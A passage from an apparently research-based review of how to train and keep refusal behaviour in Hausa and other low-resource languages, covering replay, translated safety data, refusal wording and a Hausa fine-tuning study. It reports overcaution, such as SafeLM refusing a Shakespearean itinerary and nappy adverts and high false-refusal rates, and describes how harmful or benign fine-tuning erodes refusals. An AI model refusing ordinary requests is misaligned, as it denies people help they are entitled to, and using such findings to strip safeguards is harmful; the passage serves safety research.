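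Pretraining on verdicts did make the habit of producing them harder to remove. When the researchers deliberately fine-tuned the models on harmful answers, those that had seen verdicts only in fine-tuning quickly stopped producing verdicts. The models trained with verdicts throughout held up better, but only with two protections that a company can enforce on its own servers. The company mixes some of its safety examples into each customer's training data and starts every response with the marker that opens a verdict. Removing these protections raised the unsafe-answer rate from 0% to 20.8% after harmless fine-tuning, and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. Anyone who downloads an open model and adapts it to Hausa would have to add both protections themselves.

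Li and colleagues also criticise SafeLM, Maini and colleagues' model, for refusing harmless requests. It declined to write a Japan itinerary in Shakespearean style, calling the style culturally inappropriate for the trip, and declined to write an advertisement for nappies. It scored 88.7% for helpfulness on 300 ordinary requests, compared with 93.7% for a standard model and 96.0% for the model trained with verdicts. In a test of following precise instructions, SafeLM met the requirements of 13.1% of prompts, compared with 27.4% for the standard model.

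Maini and colleagues found no increase in false refusals when they tested harmless requests on sensitive topics, although their introduction mentions a modest one. Neither their result nor the later comparison settles whether safety pretraining causes false refusals. SafeLM was trained on six times as much text as the models in the later comparison and fine-tuned on different data, so its refusals could come from the fine-tuning.

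The gains in both studies came from text that language models had written, rewritten or labelled for safety, not from more ordinary web text. Repeating either method in Hausa would require a classifier that recognises harm in Hausa, and many of the guard models that Azime and colleagues tested did poorly on African-language prompts. Rewriting would also require a model that writes good Hausa. Scale is another obstacle, because the rewritten English collection is about a thousand times the size of the filtered web text that Muennighoff and colleagues estimated for Basque or Punjabi. A team could translate some of the English dialogues instead, but it would then rely on translated refusals.

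### How raw text affects existing refusals

Teams often start with a chat model that already refuses in English, then train it on raw text in another language. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates* (Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affects safety in English. The researchers trained the OLMo 2 7B and 13B chat models on 200 million tokens each of Hausa, Igbo, Amharic, Nepali and Kyrgyz, one language at a time. Each language makes up well under 0.1% of Common Crawl.

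The models got better at the new languages but worse in English. They followed English instructions less reliably, and average scores on a set of English safety tests fell by 5.4 points for the smaller model and 8.4 for the larger. Catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities during new training, is a familiar problem. Here the raw text also lacked the formatting that separates a user's request from the model's response, so the models were trained for 200 million tokens simply to continue text.

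To limit the damage, the researchers froze half of the parameters, or weights, in most of the network. They first ran 500 English instruction examples through the model and scored each column of weights by how much it contributed:

$$S_j = \sum_i |\theta_{ij}| \times \lVert X_j \rVert$$

Here $\theta_{ij}$ is a weight in column $j$, and $\lVert X_j \rVert$ measures how strongly the English examples activate that column's input. A weight of 0.5 with an input strength of 4 contributes 2, while a weight of 1 with an input strength of 1 contributes only 1. Small weights can therefore matter if the model uses them heavily. The researchers froze the half of the columns with the highest scores and trained the rest on the new language. These are the average English safety scores over the five languages, out of 100:

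| Model | Before | All weights trained | Random half frozen | Highest-scoring half frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 85.1 | 79.7 | 83.5 | 85.0 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.1 | 73.7 | 78.3 | 80.5 |

Freezing a random half of the columns prevented more than half the loss in both models, and choosing the columns by score instead prevented most of the remaining loss. Freezing also didn't make the models worse at learning the new languages. The smaller model did slightly better on every target-language test with the highest-scoring columns frozen than with all its weights trained.

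The choice of examples for scoring the columns made little difference. In Igbo, scoring with a public set of general instructions kept the safety score almost as high as scoring with OLMo's own instruction data (84.9 against 85.1). The amount of raw text mattered more. Training all the weights on 20 million tokens of Igbo instead of 200 million lowered the smaller model's safety score only to 83.5.

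Some of the lost safety points could come from muddled responses instead of harmful ones. Even with a random half of its weight matrices frozen, one version of the smaller model mixed languages in 6.4% of its responses to English requests. For example, when asked how to look after a wooden table, it answered in a mixture of English and Igbo.

In these experiments, Yamaguchi and colleagues used a cleaned collection of web text, so the results don't show whether loosely filtered text does more damage. They also tested safety only in English, so we don't know whether the models became safer or less safe in Hausa.

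An earlier paper by the same researchers tested the target languages but didn't measure refusal. In *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, 2024), they trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on raw text in seven languages, including Amharic, Burmese and Sinhala. They also added new tokens so that the models would split words in these languages into fewer pieces. In two tests of hateful language, the trained models more often assigned a higher probability to a benign sentence than to a harmful one. Results on a test of truthfulness were mixed, and one model's score fell 14 points after training on raw text.

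The hate tests suggest that training on more text can make a model better at distinguishing acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. But a model that assigns low probability to hateful sentences may still explain how to make a poison, because the explanation can be worded politely.

### Harmless instruction data in nine languages

Harmless fine-tuning examples can weaken refusals too. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help write 1,000 ordinary prompts and responses, and checked that none concerned safety. They machine-translated these into eight more languages and fine-tuned six small chat models on one language at a time. Then they gave each model 440 harmful requests, in English and in the language it was fine-tuned on.

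Gemma-3 4B had the largest relative rise in compliance with harmful requests. After training on Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Its compliance in English generally fell after training in other languages, so a team that tested it only in English would have concluded that the training was safe.

The three smallest models show how much the effect varies. These are the shares of harmful requests that each answered before and after training on Portuguese or Hindi:

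| Model | Training language | English requests | Requests in the training language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma-3 1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

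Gemma became much less safe in both languages. Training on the English originals also raised its compliance with English requests, to 65.5%. Qwen seems to have become safer, but it also complied less often with harmless English requests after training, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that the model was simply getting worse. Its compliance in Hindi may therefore have fallen to 4.8% mostly because it had become less able to help, rather than because it had learned to refuse. The researchers also translated the models' non-English responses into English before grading them, which can hide broken language.

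Gentler training reduced the effect but did not remove it. With the weight updates scaled to a quarter of their original strength, Gemma-3 1B's compliance in Portuguese still rose from 17.7% to 42.5%. Compliance sometimes rose when scores on a general knowledge test rose and sometimes when they fell, so those scores were not a reliable warning sign.

For the two smallest Llama and Gemma models, compliance in the training language rose more in languages with more text online. Poor command of the languages with less text could explain this, since a model has to write usable text in a language to give a harmful answer in it. Irish had the least text of the nine languages and was the only one in which Gemma-3 1B didn't become much more compliant. But Irish also had the worst training data, with 17% of the sampled translations inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in the other languages, so it's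 unclear how much of the Irish result is due to the language and how much to bad translation.

These were all instruction examples, so the fourfold rise isn't direct evidence about raw Hausa web pages. But it shows that a training set with no harmful content can still weaken refusals, so checking the text for dangerous material isn't enough.

### Preserving refusals during later training

The simplest precaution is to train on raw text first and teach refusal last. Shen and colleagues used this order in their test of ALMA and found a small benefit. This order isn't always possible, because some developers release only a chat model, which already has its safety training, and a team may want to add more Hausa text after teaching refusal.

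Another option is replay, which mixes some stored safety examples into the later training. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) compared several such methods. They taught Llama 2 7B to refuse with 10,000 English safety examples, half harmful and half harmless, and then trained it on 5,000 maths problems. The unsafe-answer rate was 66.0% after ordinary training and 0.5% with dark experience replay, which used 250 stored safety examples.

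The method stores each harmful prompt with the scores that the safe model gave to every possible next token. Later training minimises

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss on new data} + \lambda\,\lVert f(x) - z \rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the stored scores for prompt $x$, $f(x)$ is the current model's scores, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the training protects the old behaviour. If the model starts to favour "Sure" over "Sorry" after a stored prompt, its scores drift from $z$ and the penalty rises.

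Maths accuracy was slightly lower with replay, at 22.0% compared with 24.8% under ordinary training. False refusals were a bigger problem. Alssum and colleagues measured them in a harder setting, where a tenth of the new data was harmful requests with harmful answers. The replay model refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% for the ordinary model. But its unsafe-answer rate was only 2.3%, compared with 76.7% for the ordinary model.

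Another method, learning without forgetting, needs no stored examples. It penalises changes in the model's internal activations on the new data. In the same setting, it had an unsafe-answer rate of 2.7% and refused only 3.0% of the harmless prompts. But when harmful examples made up a fifth of the new data, its unsafe-answer rate rose to 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for replay. This makes it riskier than replay for data that nobody has checked.

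Replay needs few examples. In the harder setting, the unsafe-answer rate was 2.3% with 250 stored examples and 3.5% with 50. A speaker could check 50 Hausa examples in an afternoon. Alssum and colleagues worked only in English, so it's unclear whether stored English refusals would protect Hausa ones. Since Gemma-3 4B became more compliant in Portuguese but generally not in English, a team should store examples in both English and the target language, and test refusals in both after each round of training.

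## Producing safety examples in the target language

Refusal training and replay both need safety examples in the target language, and few already exist. The cheapest way to make them is to machine-translate an English collection, but the translation may turn a harmful request into a harmless one or a refusal into some other response.

Much of the research on such data is about safety filters, also called guard models, rather than chat models. Filters are trained on labeled texts, so a team training a chat model can reuse the harmful prompts but has to supply the refusals itself. Findings about filters may also not apply to a chat model's refusals.

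### What already exists

In August 2026, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru audited the safety data available in Hausa, Swahili and French in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*. They assessed each language in a dataset separately, as a "slice", because a dataset can have carefully written French and unchecked machine-translated Hausa. For each of 25 slices, they filled in 31 fields, including who wrote the text, who checked it, which harms it covers and how many examples there are. They compared each dataset paper's claims with its tables and released files. They rated every slice on six kinds of gap: the origin of the text, agreement between annotators, access, coverage of harms, reuse of older text, and measured quality.

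Coverage differed sharply by type of harm. "Native" here means that people wrote the text in that language:

| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Self-harm | None | Adapted translation | Native and translated |
| Extremism | None | Native, partial | Translated |
| Sexual content | Translated | Adapted translation | Native and translated |
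| Misinformation | Synthetic or translated | Native | Translated |

A collection can list Hausa among its languages and self-harm among its harms without having any Hausa examples about self-harm. Readers couldn't see this gap from the overall figures, and they may not be able to see how little has been checked either. Only 6 of the 25 slices came with an annotator agreement rate for that language's labels.

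Published dataset sizes can also be misleading. The paper on TukaBench, a set of prompts for attacking models in African languages, describes 986 Hausa prompts, but the release contained 300. Another project advertised 17,150 labelled tweets, but the folder that was supposed to hold them didn't exist. A Swahili collection of 101,014 items merges three older ones, so a developer who combines all four counts the same tweets twice.

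Only one person rated each slice in the audit, and Onuoha and colleagues didn't measure how well a second rater would have agreed. They found datasets by following citations and searching, so they may have missed some. The audit also predates AfriGuard and the Hausa training set of Lemofouet and colleagues, both from October 2026, though self-harm isn't one of the Hausa set's six harm groups.

### Choosing prompts and harm categories

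Lemofouet and colleagues started from PKU-SafeRLHF, an English collection of about 70,000 prompts. Each prompt has two candidate responses with labels for safety and for 19 categories of harm. The researchers dropped four categories they considered irrelevant to Hausa speakers (copyright, privacy violation, white-collar crime and animal abuse) and merged the other 15 into six groups.

Dropping categories saves translation work, but the model then gets no Hausa examples of those harms. Dropping copyright is easier to justify than dropping privacy, since people in Kano can also publish a former partner's photos or phone number. A team should ask speakers of the language before removing a category, set a minimum number of examples for each one it keeps, and count the examples again after filtering.

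The choice of English source also matters. In *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) built a safety filter that the Singapore government uses. They tried several public datasets and dropped those that lowered its accuracy, including Aegis 2.0, an English collection that NVIDIA researchers chose as the basis for a dataset in nine languages.

### What translation does to safety data

Softening, the loss of harmful meaning, is the best-documented error. Lemofouet and colleagues saw it in Hausa, and one of their four editing passes included restoring the harmful meaning. A softened prompt is still paired with the original refusal. If "How do I scare my tenant into leaving?" becomes "How do I ask my tenant to leave?", training on the pair teaches the model to refuse a harmless question. Softening can also make the rejected answer in a preference pair harmless, so the model learns to prefer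 a refusal over acceptable help.

Refusals can also lose their meaning in translation. "I can't help with that" might become an apology or a remark about being too weak to help. A filter for harmful text won't catch these errors, because a muddled refusal is also harmless.

Language models may also refuse to translate harmful text, or clean it up without saying so. *Lost in Localization* (2025) attributes this cleaning to the models' built-in safety filters. If nobody checks the output, the translator's refusal can end up in the dataset in place of the prompt. Dropping those cases only partly solves the problem, because the most harmful requests are probably the most likely to be lost. Many projects use conventional translation software instead, and one Hindi project used it only for its unsafe samples.

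In *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation*, Ge, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried to make a language model keep the harmful tone of text when translating it from Singlish into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Singlish is Singapore's mixture of English, Malay, Hokkien and other languages. They began with 20 sentences, some harmful and some benign. Three models translated each sentence, and over three rounds annotators chose the best version or wrote their own. In Malay, only 2 of the 20 winning translations came from a model, apparently because annotators preferred colloquial spellings.

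The researchers then gave the winning translations as examples to GPT-4o mini, which had done best of four models in an automatic test. In that test, each model translated the 20 sentences and then translated its own output back into Singlish, and a program measured how similar the result was to the original. Later, people rated 200 new translations by GPT-4o mini for meaning and tone:

| Language | Similarity after translating back | Human rating out of 5 | Human rating of the 20 winning translations |
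|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 77.1 | 3.83 | 4.07 |
| Malay | 80.1 | 4.09 | 4.08 |
| Tamil | 80.5 | 2.49 | 3.30 |

Tamil had the highest automatic similarity score and by far the lowest human rating. The similarity score may mostly reflect the topic, and a model translating its Tamil back into Singlish can restore rudeness that the Tamil lacked. Only two annotators rated the Tamil, and both tended to give low marks, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. But they also described specific faults, including softened insults and polite substitutes for rude words.

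*Lost in Localization* describes using an optimised GPT-4o mini setup to turn 1,341 Singlish examples into 5,364 examples in four languages, with human checks at several points. The translations kept the safety labels of the originals, so a label is wrong if the translation lost the original's insult.

Tan and colleagues measured what this kind of data does to a filter. They used GPT-4o mini to translate their Singlish training texts into Malay and Tamil, then tested the filter on three sets of Tamil text. The figures are F1 scores:

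| Training text | RabakBench | SGHateCheck | SGToxicGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singlish only | 50.9 | 45.6 | 30.0 |
| Singlish with translated Malay and Tamil | 23.1 | 36.5 | 23.1 |
| Translated Tamil only | 21.2 | 21.3 | 9.2 |

Adding translations made the filter worse on every Tamil test, even though the Singlish-only version had seen no translated Tamil. Tan and colleagues suspect that the translations lost their toxicity or missed the context, which fits the poor Tamil ratings in the other study. The result may not hold for all translated data, because GPT-4o mini translated Tamil worst and the filter depends on a multilingual model that represents Tamil poorly. It also may not hold for chat models, which learn the wording of responses, while a filter learns only to reproduce labels.

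### CultureGuard

NVIDIA's CultureGuard is the most developed attempt to catch these errors automatically. Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, turned Aegis 2.0 into 386,661 samples in English and eight other languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Thai. The method has four stages:

1. A language model separates English samples tied to a particular culture from generic ones. A question about robbing a house is generic, while a joke about an ethnic group is not.
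2. Another model rewrites the culturally specific samples, still in English, with names, places and customs from the target culture. The researchers chose Mixtral-8x22B partly because it doesn't refuse to rewrite harmful text. A panel of models labels the new version, and the sample stays only if the majority label matches the original one.
3. Google Translate, which also doesn't refuse, translates everything.
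4. The researchers translate each sample back into English, label it again with an English safety filter, and discard it if the label has changed. A language model also rates the translation, and samples below 3.5 out of 5 go too.

The dataset is used to train a separate safety filter, not to teach a chat model to refuse. With plain translation, the filter's average F1 across eight tests was 81.7. Cultural adaptation raised it to 82.8, extra examples of attempts to trick a model raised it to 83.1, and quality filtering raised it to 84.2. Adaptation helped only a little, perhaps because the rewriting model sometimes changed only surface details or returned the text unchanged.

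Lemofouet and colleagues write in their systematic review that native speakers validated this dataset. Joshi and colleagues, however, describe a method that needs no human input, and mention only a manual check of a small subset of the adaptations. None of the nine languages has as little text as Hausa, so it is unclear how well the method would work in Hausa.

Translating requests back into English catches the worst softening, where an unsafe request becomes a safe one. It misses requests that have become milder but still count as unsafe, and errors that cancel out, such as a wrong Hausa word that the program translates back into the right English one. If the error occurs in the translation back, the filter discards a good example, which is a bigger loss for a language with few of them.

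### How much checking by speakers is enough

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) combined local knowledge with machine translation. Google's Amplify Initiative had collected 8,091 queries in seven languages from 155 experts in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda, including health workers, teachers, religious leaders and lawyers. The researchers used some of the English queries. One is about young Nigerian smokers who believe their age protects them from harm.

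For each query, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for how a chatbot should behave, taking the country into account. Two other models wrote one conversation that follows the rules and one that breaks them. Google Translate then produced versions in African languages. The experts shaped the topics but did not write the Hausa text. UbuntuGuard is also a test for safety filters, and a conversation that follows its rules need not contain a refusal.

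An automatic grader scored the translated test material from 0 to 100. To set a pass mark, one native speaker each of Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba read 20 pairs of rules and conversations. The researchers settled on 70 and discarded any pair in which either part scored lower:

| Language | Average score, rules | Average score, conversations | Test pairs before | Test pairs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
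| Swahili | 93.3 | 97.0 | 435 | 435 |
| Hausa | 66.4 | 93.3 | 468 | 278 |
| Nyanja | 48.6 | 93.0 | 144 | 39 |
| Igbo | 42.6 | 92.4 | 388 | 98 |

The final test set has 2,307 pairs in ten African languages, an average of about 230 per language, though Nyanja has only 39. The researchers dropped an eleventh language, Tumbuka, which scored close to zero.

The Hausa score of 66.4 is an average for the test pairs before Abdullahi and colleagues removed 190 of them, so it only partly supports Onuoha and colleagues' claim that substandard material stayed in the release. The bigger concern is the 1,656 Hausa training pairs, which the researchers didn't score because of the cost. If these pairs failed at the same rate as the test pairs, about 670 would fall below the pass mark.

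Reading 20 random examples is enough to catch very common errors, but if a speaker finds none, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%. Azime and colleagues instead had three native speakers judge every AfriGuard example and took the majority vote. A team with one speaker could have that person check the meaning of every harmful prompt and refusal first, then polish the grammar if time allows.

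### Writing prompts locally

Speakers can also write prompts from scratch. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues argue for this approach when testing safety filters for Southeast Asian languages, because prompts translated from English miss local politics and region-specific misinformation.

*AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) describes a dataset of 2,951 Albanian prompts in 11 categories, with at least 200 prompts in each. The instructions called for short, realistic messages that either a vulnerable person or someone with bad intentions might send, and the prompts average under nine tokens. Every prompt had to fit exactly one category, and a project manager removed duplicates and unclear cases.

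Each prompt must fit a single harm category, which makes the prompts easy to count but excludes requests that mix harms, such as blackmail with sexual images. The prompts are also in standard Albanian, without regional dialects or slang, and Zaghouani and colleagues acknowledge that harmful requests often use both. The dataset contains no refusals, so a team would have to write them before using it for training.

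Existing online comments are another source of local language. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite comments from Singaporean forums as chatbot requests, and the rewritten versions kept the slang. Their filter's average F1 was 80.3% when trained on local comments alone, 45.3% on public English data alone, and 81.5% on both. Their final training set has more than five times as many local comments as English texts. If the comparison used similar proportions, the larger amount of local data may explain part of the difference.

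For Hausa, a sensible approach is to translate generic requests, such as those about burglary, and have Hausa speakers write the prompts about self-harm and sexual content. Speakers tend to discuss these subjects through euphemisms and hints that translating English prompts can't produce.

### Wording the refusal

English refusals usually open with a stock phrase, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and then give a reason. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (September 2026) tested what models learn from each part. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary English examples and 256 safety examples, changing only the form of the safety responses. They measured how often the models answered harmless prompts that sound dangerous (from XSTest) and harmful prompts (from MaliciousInstruct). Partial refusals of harmless prompts didn't count as answers.

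| Form of the safety responses | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless answered | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful answered | Mistral-7B, harmless answered | Mistral-7B, harmful answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase, then reason | 39% | 2% | 49% | 0% |
| Stock phrase only | 48% | 2% | 56% | 1% |
| Reason, then stock phrase | 60% | 4% | 60% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 6% | 75% | 6% |
| Reason only, naming the request | 80% | 5% | 83% | 8% |

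Removing the stock phrase greatly reduced false refusals, and naming the request reduced them further. For example, "Counterfeiting money is illegal" worked better than "this kind of behaviour is illegal". The rate of harmful answers rose slightly as a result.

Kim and Kim argue that models learn to associate a fixed opening with alarming words rather than harmful intentions. In one test, they added a stock refusal phrase only to responses to harmful prompts containing the word "shoot". The model then answered 72% of harmless prompts containing that word, compared with 88% when the training responses gave only reasons. Using 15 different refusal phrases instead of one helped, but Llama still answered only 55% of the harmless XSTest prompts. Even a friendly fixed opening, "Thank you for asking!", lowered that share from 71% to 44%, so repetition seems to be part of the problem.

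Machine translation won't remove this repetition, since a program that translates the same English phrase 3,000 times will mostly produce the same Hausa phrase. But the experiment was in English, and removing the phrase is riskier in a language the model writes badly. If a response in clumsy Hausa gives a reason without explicitly refusing, a reader may mistake it for general advice, and a refusal detector may not count it. Including reasons also adds sentences that the translator may get wrong.

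Giving the reason first and declining at the end is a reasonable compromise. In the table, this order kept about two-thirds of the reason-only gain for Llama and two-fifths for Mistral, and the response still declines explicitly. A speaker could write a dozen natural ways to decline in an hour, and the team could rotate them.

Teams that copy refusals from a stronger model should remove the ambiguous ones. Lemofouet and colleagues review an experiment that trained open multilingual models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. Without filtering, attacks on the trained models succeeded up to 16.6 percentage points more often, because some of the refusals were ambiguous. Removing those refusals reduced this increase.

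### Harmless examples

Harmless training examples keep the model from learning to refuse everything. They should include both ordinary requests and near misses, which are harmless requests that share a subject or vocabulary with harmful ones. Near misses matter most in languages such as Amharic and Swahili, where models are poor at telling similar-sounding prompts apart.

English near misses often depend on words with two meanings, and the second meaning may be lost in translation. "Where can I shoot a good photo?" sounds dangerous only because English uses the same verb for guns and cameras. The Hausa version will probably use the ordinary verb for taking a picture, which makes it too easy to be useful. But Hausa has its own ambiguous words, such as *kashe*, which means to kill but is also used for switching off a light and spending money. Hausa speakers can use such words to write better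 near misses than a translator can produce from English examples.

Harmless prompts also need a quota. Tan and colleagues asked native speakers of Chinese, Malay and Tamil to write a mix of borderline safe and unsafe tests, with at least five for each type of harm. The final set had 309 unsafe tests and only 82 safe ones. The simplest quota pairs every harmful prompt with a harmless one that has the same setting and similar words.

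### From an English prompt to a Hausa example

Suppose the source collection contains the request "Write a text that looks like it's from Chase so my elderly neighbours send me their PINs." The English glosses below show how the request could change before it enters a Hausa training set.

| Step | Result | What the check catches |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt the English | A Nigerian bank replaces Chase | A second reader confirms that the request is still fraud |
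| Translate with a chat model | "I cannot translate this message" | A search for refusals and missing bank names finds it, and the team switches to a conventional translator |
| Translate again | "Write a text from the bank reminding my elderly neighbours to protect their PINs" | Translated back into English, the label changes from unsafe to safe |
| Repair the prompt | "Write a text asking my elderly neighbours for their PINs" | The label is unsafe again, but a speaker notices that the pretence has gone and restores it |
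| Translate the refusal | "I cannot help you get to the bank" | The label check passes it as harmless, and only the speaker sees that it no longer refuses |
| Write the final refusal | "Posing as a bank to get people's PINs is theft, and your neighbours could lose their savings. I won't write this message." | A second speaker, seeing only the Hausa, confirms that it declines and sounds natural |
| Add a harmless partner | "Write a text warning my elderly neighbours about people who pretend to be their bank", with a helpful answer | The speaker confirms that the request is harmless and the answer helps |

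The automatic checks caught the translator's refusal and the prompt that had become harmless, but missed the lost pretence and the broken refusal. A team relying on these checks alone would have trained its model to respond to a request for help with fraud with a remark about getting to the bank, instead of a clear refusal. The team should store the uncorrected translations alongside the final versions so that it can train one model on each and measure whether the speaker's corrections were worth the cost.

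## The Hausa experiment: 3,000 corrected examples against 10,000 mostly uncorrected ones

The October 2026 Hausa study by Lemofouet and colleagues is the most direct test of uncorrected safety examples. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on 3,000 machine-translated examples that people had corrected, and another copy on the same 3,000 plus 7,000 uncorrected ones. With SFT, the copy trained on the larger set refused fewer harmless requests and wrote better Hausa. With DPO, the extra examples made almost no difference.

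The larger set contains the smaller one, so the study tests whether adding uncorrected examples to corrected ones helps, not whether a large uncorrected set can replace a small corrected one.

### The training data

The English examples come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that Lemofouet and colleagues describe as having about 70,000 prompts. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports 44,600 prompts and 166,800 pairs of responses, so the 70,000 figure may refer to pairs. Language models wrote 77.6% of the prompts, and small models built on Meta's Llama wrote the responses. Human annotators, helped by GPT-4, labelled each response safe or unsafe.

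A safe response in this collection isn't always a refusal. In one published example, someone facing a lawsuit asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. The safe response warns that bribery is illegal and suggests asking a lawyer about legal ways to settle. The advice is sensible, but it teaches a model to redirect people as much as to decline.

After removing four categories of harm, Lemofouet and colleagues had about 10,000 examples, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. They split these into sets of 3,000 and 7,000 with a similar mix of harms. Google Translate translated each part separately, so the wording of one part couldn't affect the translation of another. Human editors then went through the 3,000 in four passes:

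- For fluency, they corrected the grammar and made the Hausa idiomatic.
- For meaning, they restored the harm in rejected responses and checked that each preferred response really refused.
- For register, they adjusted the level of formality to match how people would write in practice.
- For local relevance, they replaced Western organisations and situations with realistic local ones.

The researchers rated 40% of the examples as low in sensitivity, 40% as medium and 20% as high, meaning the content could directly enable real-world harm. They don't mention adding ordinary requests with helpful answers to balance the refusals.

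### Training, tests and results

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. They applied SFT with each dataset, then DPO to each of the two resulting models. Including the untuned model, this gave five configurations.

They tested all five on 500 harmful Hausa prompts from their own dataset and 200 harmless ones from Aya, a collection of instructions whose Hausa portion was written by native speakers. Gemini graded the responses for safety, helpfulness and language quality. The quality scores below run from 0 to 1.

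| Configuration | Refusal rate | False refusal rate | Helpfulness rate | Quality, harmful prompts | Quality, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 100% | 9.6% | 25.6% | 0.021 | 0.165 |
| SFT, 3,000 corrected | 100% | 40.5% | 18.0% | 0.238 | 0.203 |
| SFT, all 10,000 | 100% | 24.5% | 26.0% | 0.350 | 0.268 |
| DPO, 3,000 corrected | 100% | 11.0% | 25.5% | 0.023 | 0.143 |
| DPO, all 10,000 | 100% | 11.0% | 23.5% | 0.036 | 0.133 |

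The main result is in the two SFT rows, where adding the uncorrected examples cut false refusals from 40.5% to 24.5% and raised the quality score for responses to harmful prompts from 0.238 to 0.350. The paper also reports that the combined share of high- and medium-quality responses rose from 32% to 45%, so even the best configuration wrote poor Hausa in more than half its responses to harmful prompts. Together, the scores and combined shares imply that the share rated high rose from about 16% to 25%.

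Compared with the untuned model, the model trained with SFT on all 10,000 examples wrote much better Hausa but wasn't more helpful. It also refused more harmless requests, though the increase was only about half as large as after training on the corrected set alone.

### How much could be due to chance

The two false refusal rates correspond to 81 and 49 of the 200 harmless prompts. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between them would typically vary by chance, is

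$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.405 \times 0.595}{200} + \frac{0.245 \times 0.755}{200}} \approx 0.046$$

The 16-point gap is about 3.5 times this standard error of 4.6 points. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 2,000 tries. The true difference could plausibly be from 7 to 25 points.

This formula treats the two sets of results as independent, but both models answered the same prompts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends comparing models prompt by prompt in such cases, using

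$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the two models' results on a prompt, with 1 for a false refusal and 0 otherwise. If the models tend to refuse the same prompts, the covariance is positive and the standard error shrinks. The Hausa paper reports only totals, but these are enough to bound the standard error. If the first model also refused all 49 prompts that the second falsely refused, the standard error would be 2.6 points. If the models never refused the same prompt, it would be 5.6 points, and the gap would still be 2.9 standard errors.

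The gain in quality on harmful prompts is more than four standard errors, so it is also hard to attribute to chance. The 8-point gain in helpfulness is less certain, at about two standard errors.

However, these calculations account only for variation from the choice of prompts. The paper appears to report one training run per configuration, and a different random seed (which sets, among other things, the order of the examples) could have produced somewhat different models. On one of two tests that Wang examined, models that differed only in their training seed showed significant differences more often than the usual formulas predict.

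### More examples, noisier examples or longer training

Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that a large amount of noisy data is very helpful for SFT. But the two training sets differ in several ways:

| | Smaller set | Larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Share corrected | 100% | 30% |
| Training updates, if both had equal passes | 1× | 3.3× |

The researchers had no set of 3,000 uncorrected examples and no set of 10,000 corrected ones, so they couldn't measure the effects of amount and noise separately. They suggest that the extra examples helped by exposing the model to more varied Hausa, which it learns to imitate in SFT. This is plausible, but longer training could also explain the improvement. The paper doesn't give the learning rate or the number of passes over the data. If the number of passes was the same for both sets, the larger set gave the model more than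 three times as much training.

The content of the examples could matter too. The editors made sure every preferred response in the corrected set was a refusal, but nobody checked the other 7,000. Some of those responses probably redirect the user, as in the bribery example, or offer harmless advice. Translation may also have made some prompts nearly harmless. If so, the larger set contained a smaller share of clear refusals, and the model may have refused less often for that reason alone. Adding ordinary requests with helpful answers would be a better way to get the same benefit.

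A team that already has 3,000 corrected examples has good reason to try adding cheap translations, whichever explanation is right, because adding them improved the model in this study. But the result is little help to a team deciding whether to pay for corrections in the first place, because both SFT models were trained with them.

### What the safety scores leave out

Every configuration has a refusal rate of 100%, so the study can't show whether uncorrected data made the model more or less safe. The judge labelled no responses unsafe in 2,500 judgements, but a faulty judge that labelled everything safe would have produced the same results.

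The researchers could easily rule this out by running the judge on the rejected responses from the corrected set. Editors had restored the harmful meaning in those responses, so a working judge should label nearly all of them unsafe.

The paper's appendix includes responses from all five configurations. Several aren't refusals, though they must have been counted as such. When asked how to steal candles from Bath & Body Works, both DPO models produced incoherent text about the shop. The model trained with SFT on all 10,000 examples told the user that they couldn't steal the candles, then offered suggestions for getting some, which Lemofouet and colleagues describe as workarounds. The paper prints only the start of this response, so the suggestions may have been harmless, such as waiting for a sale.

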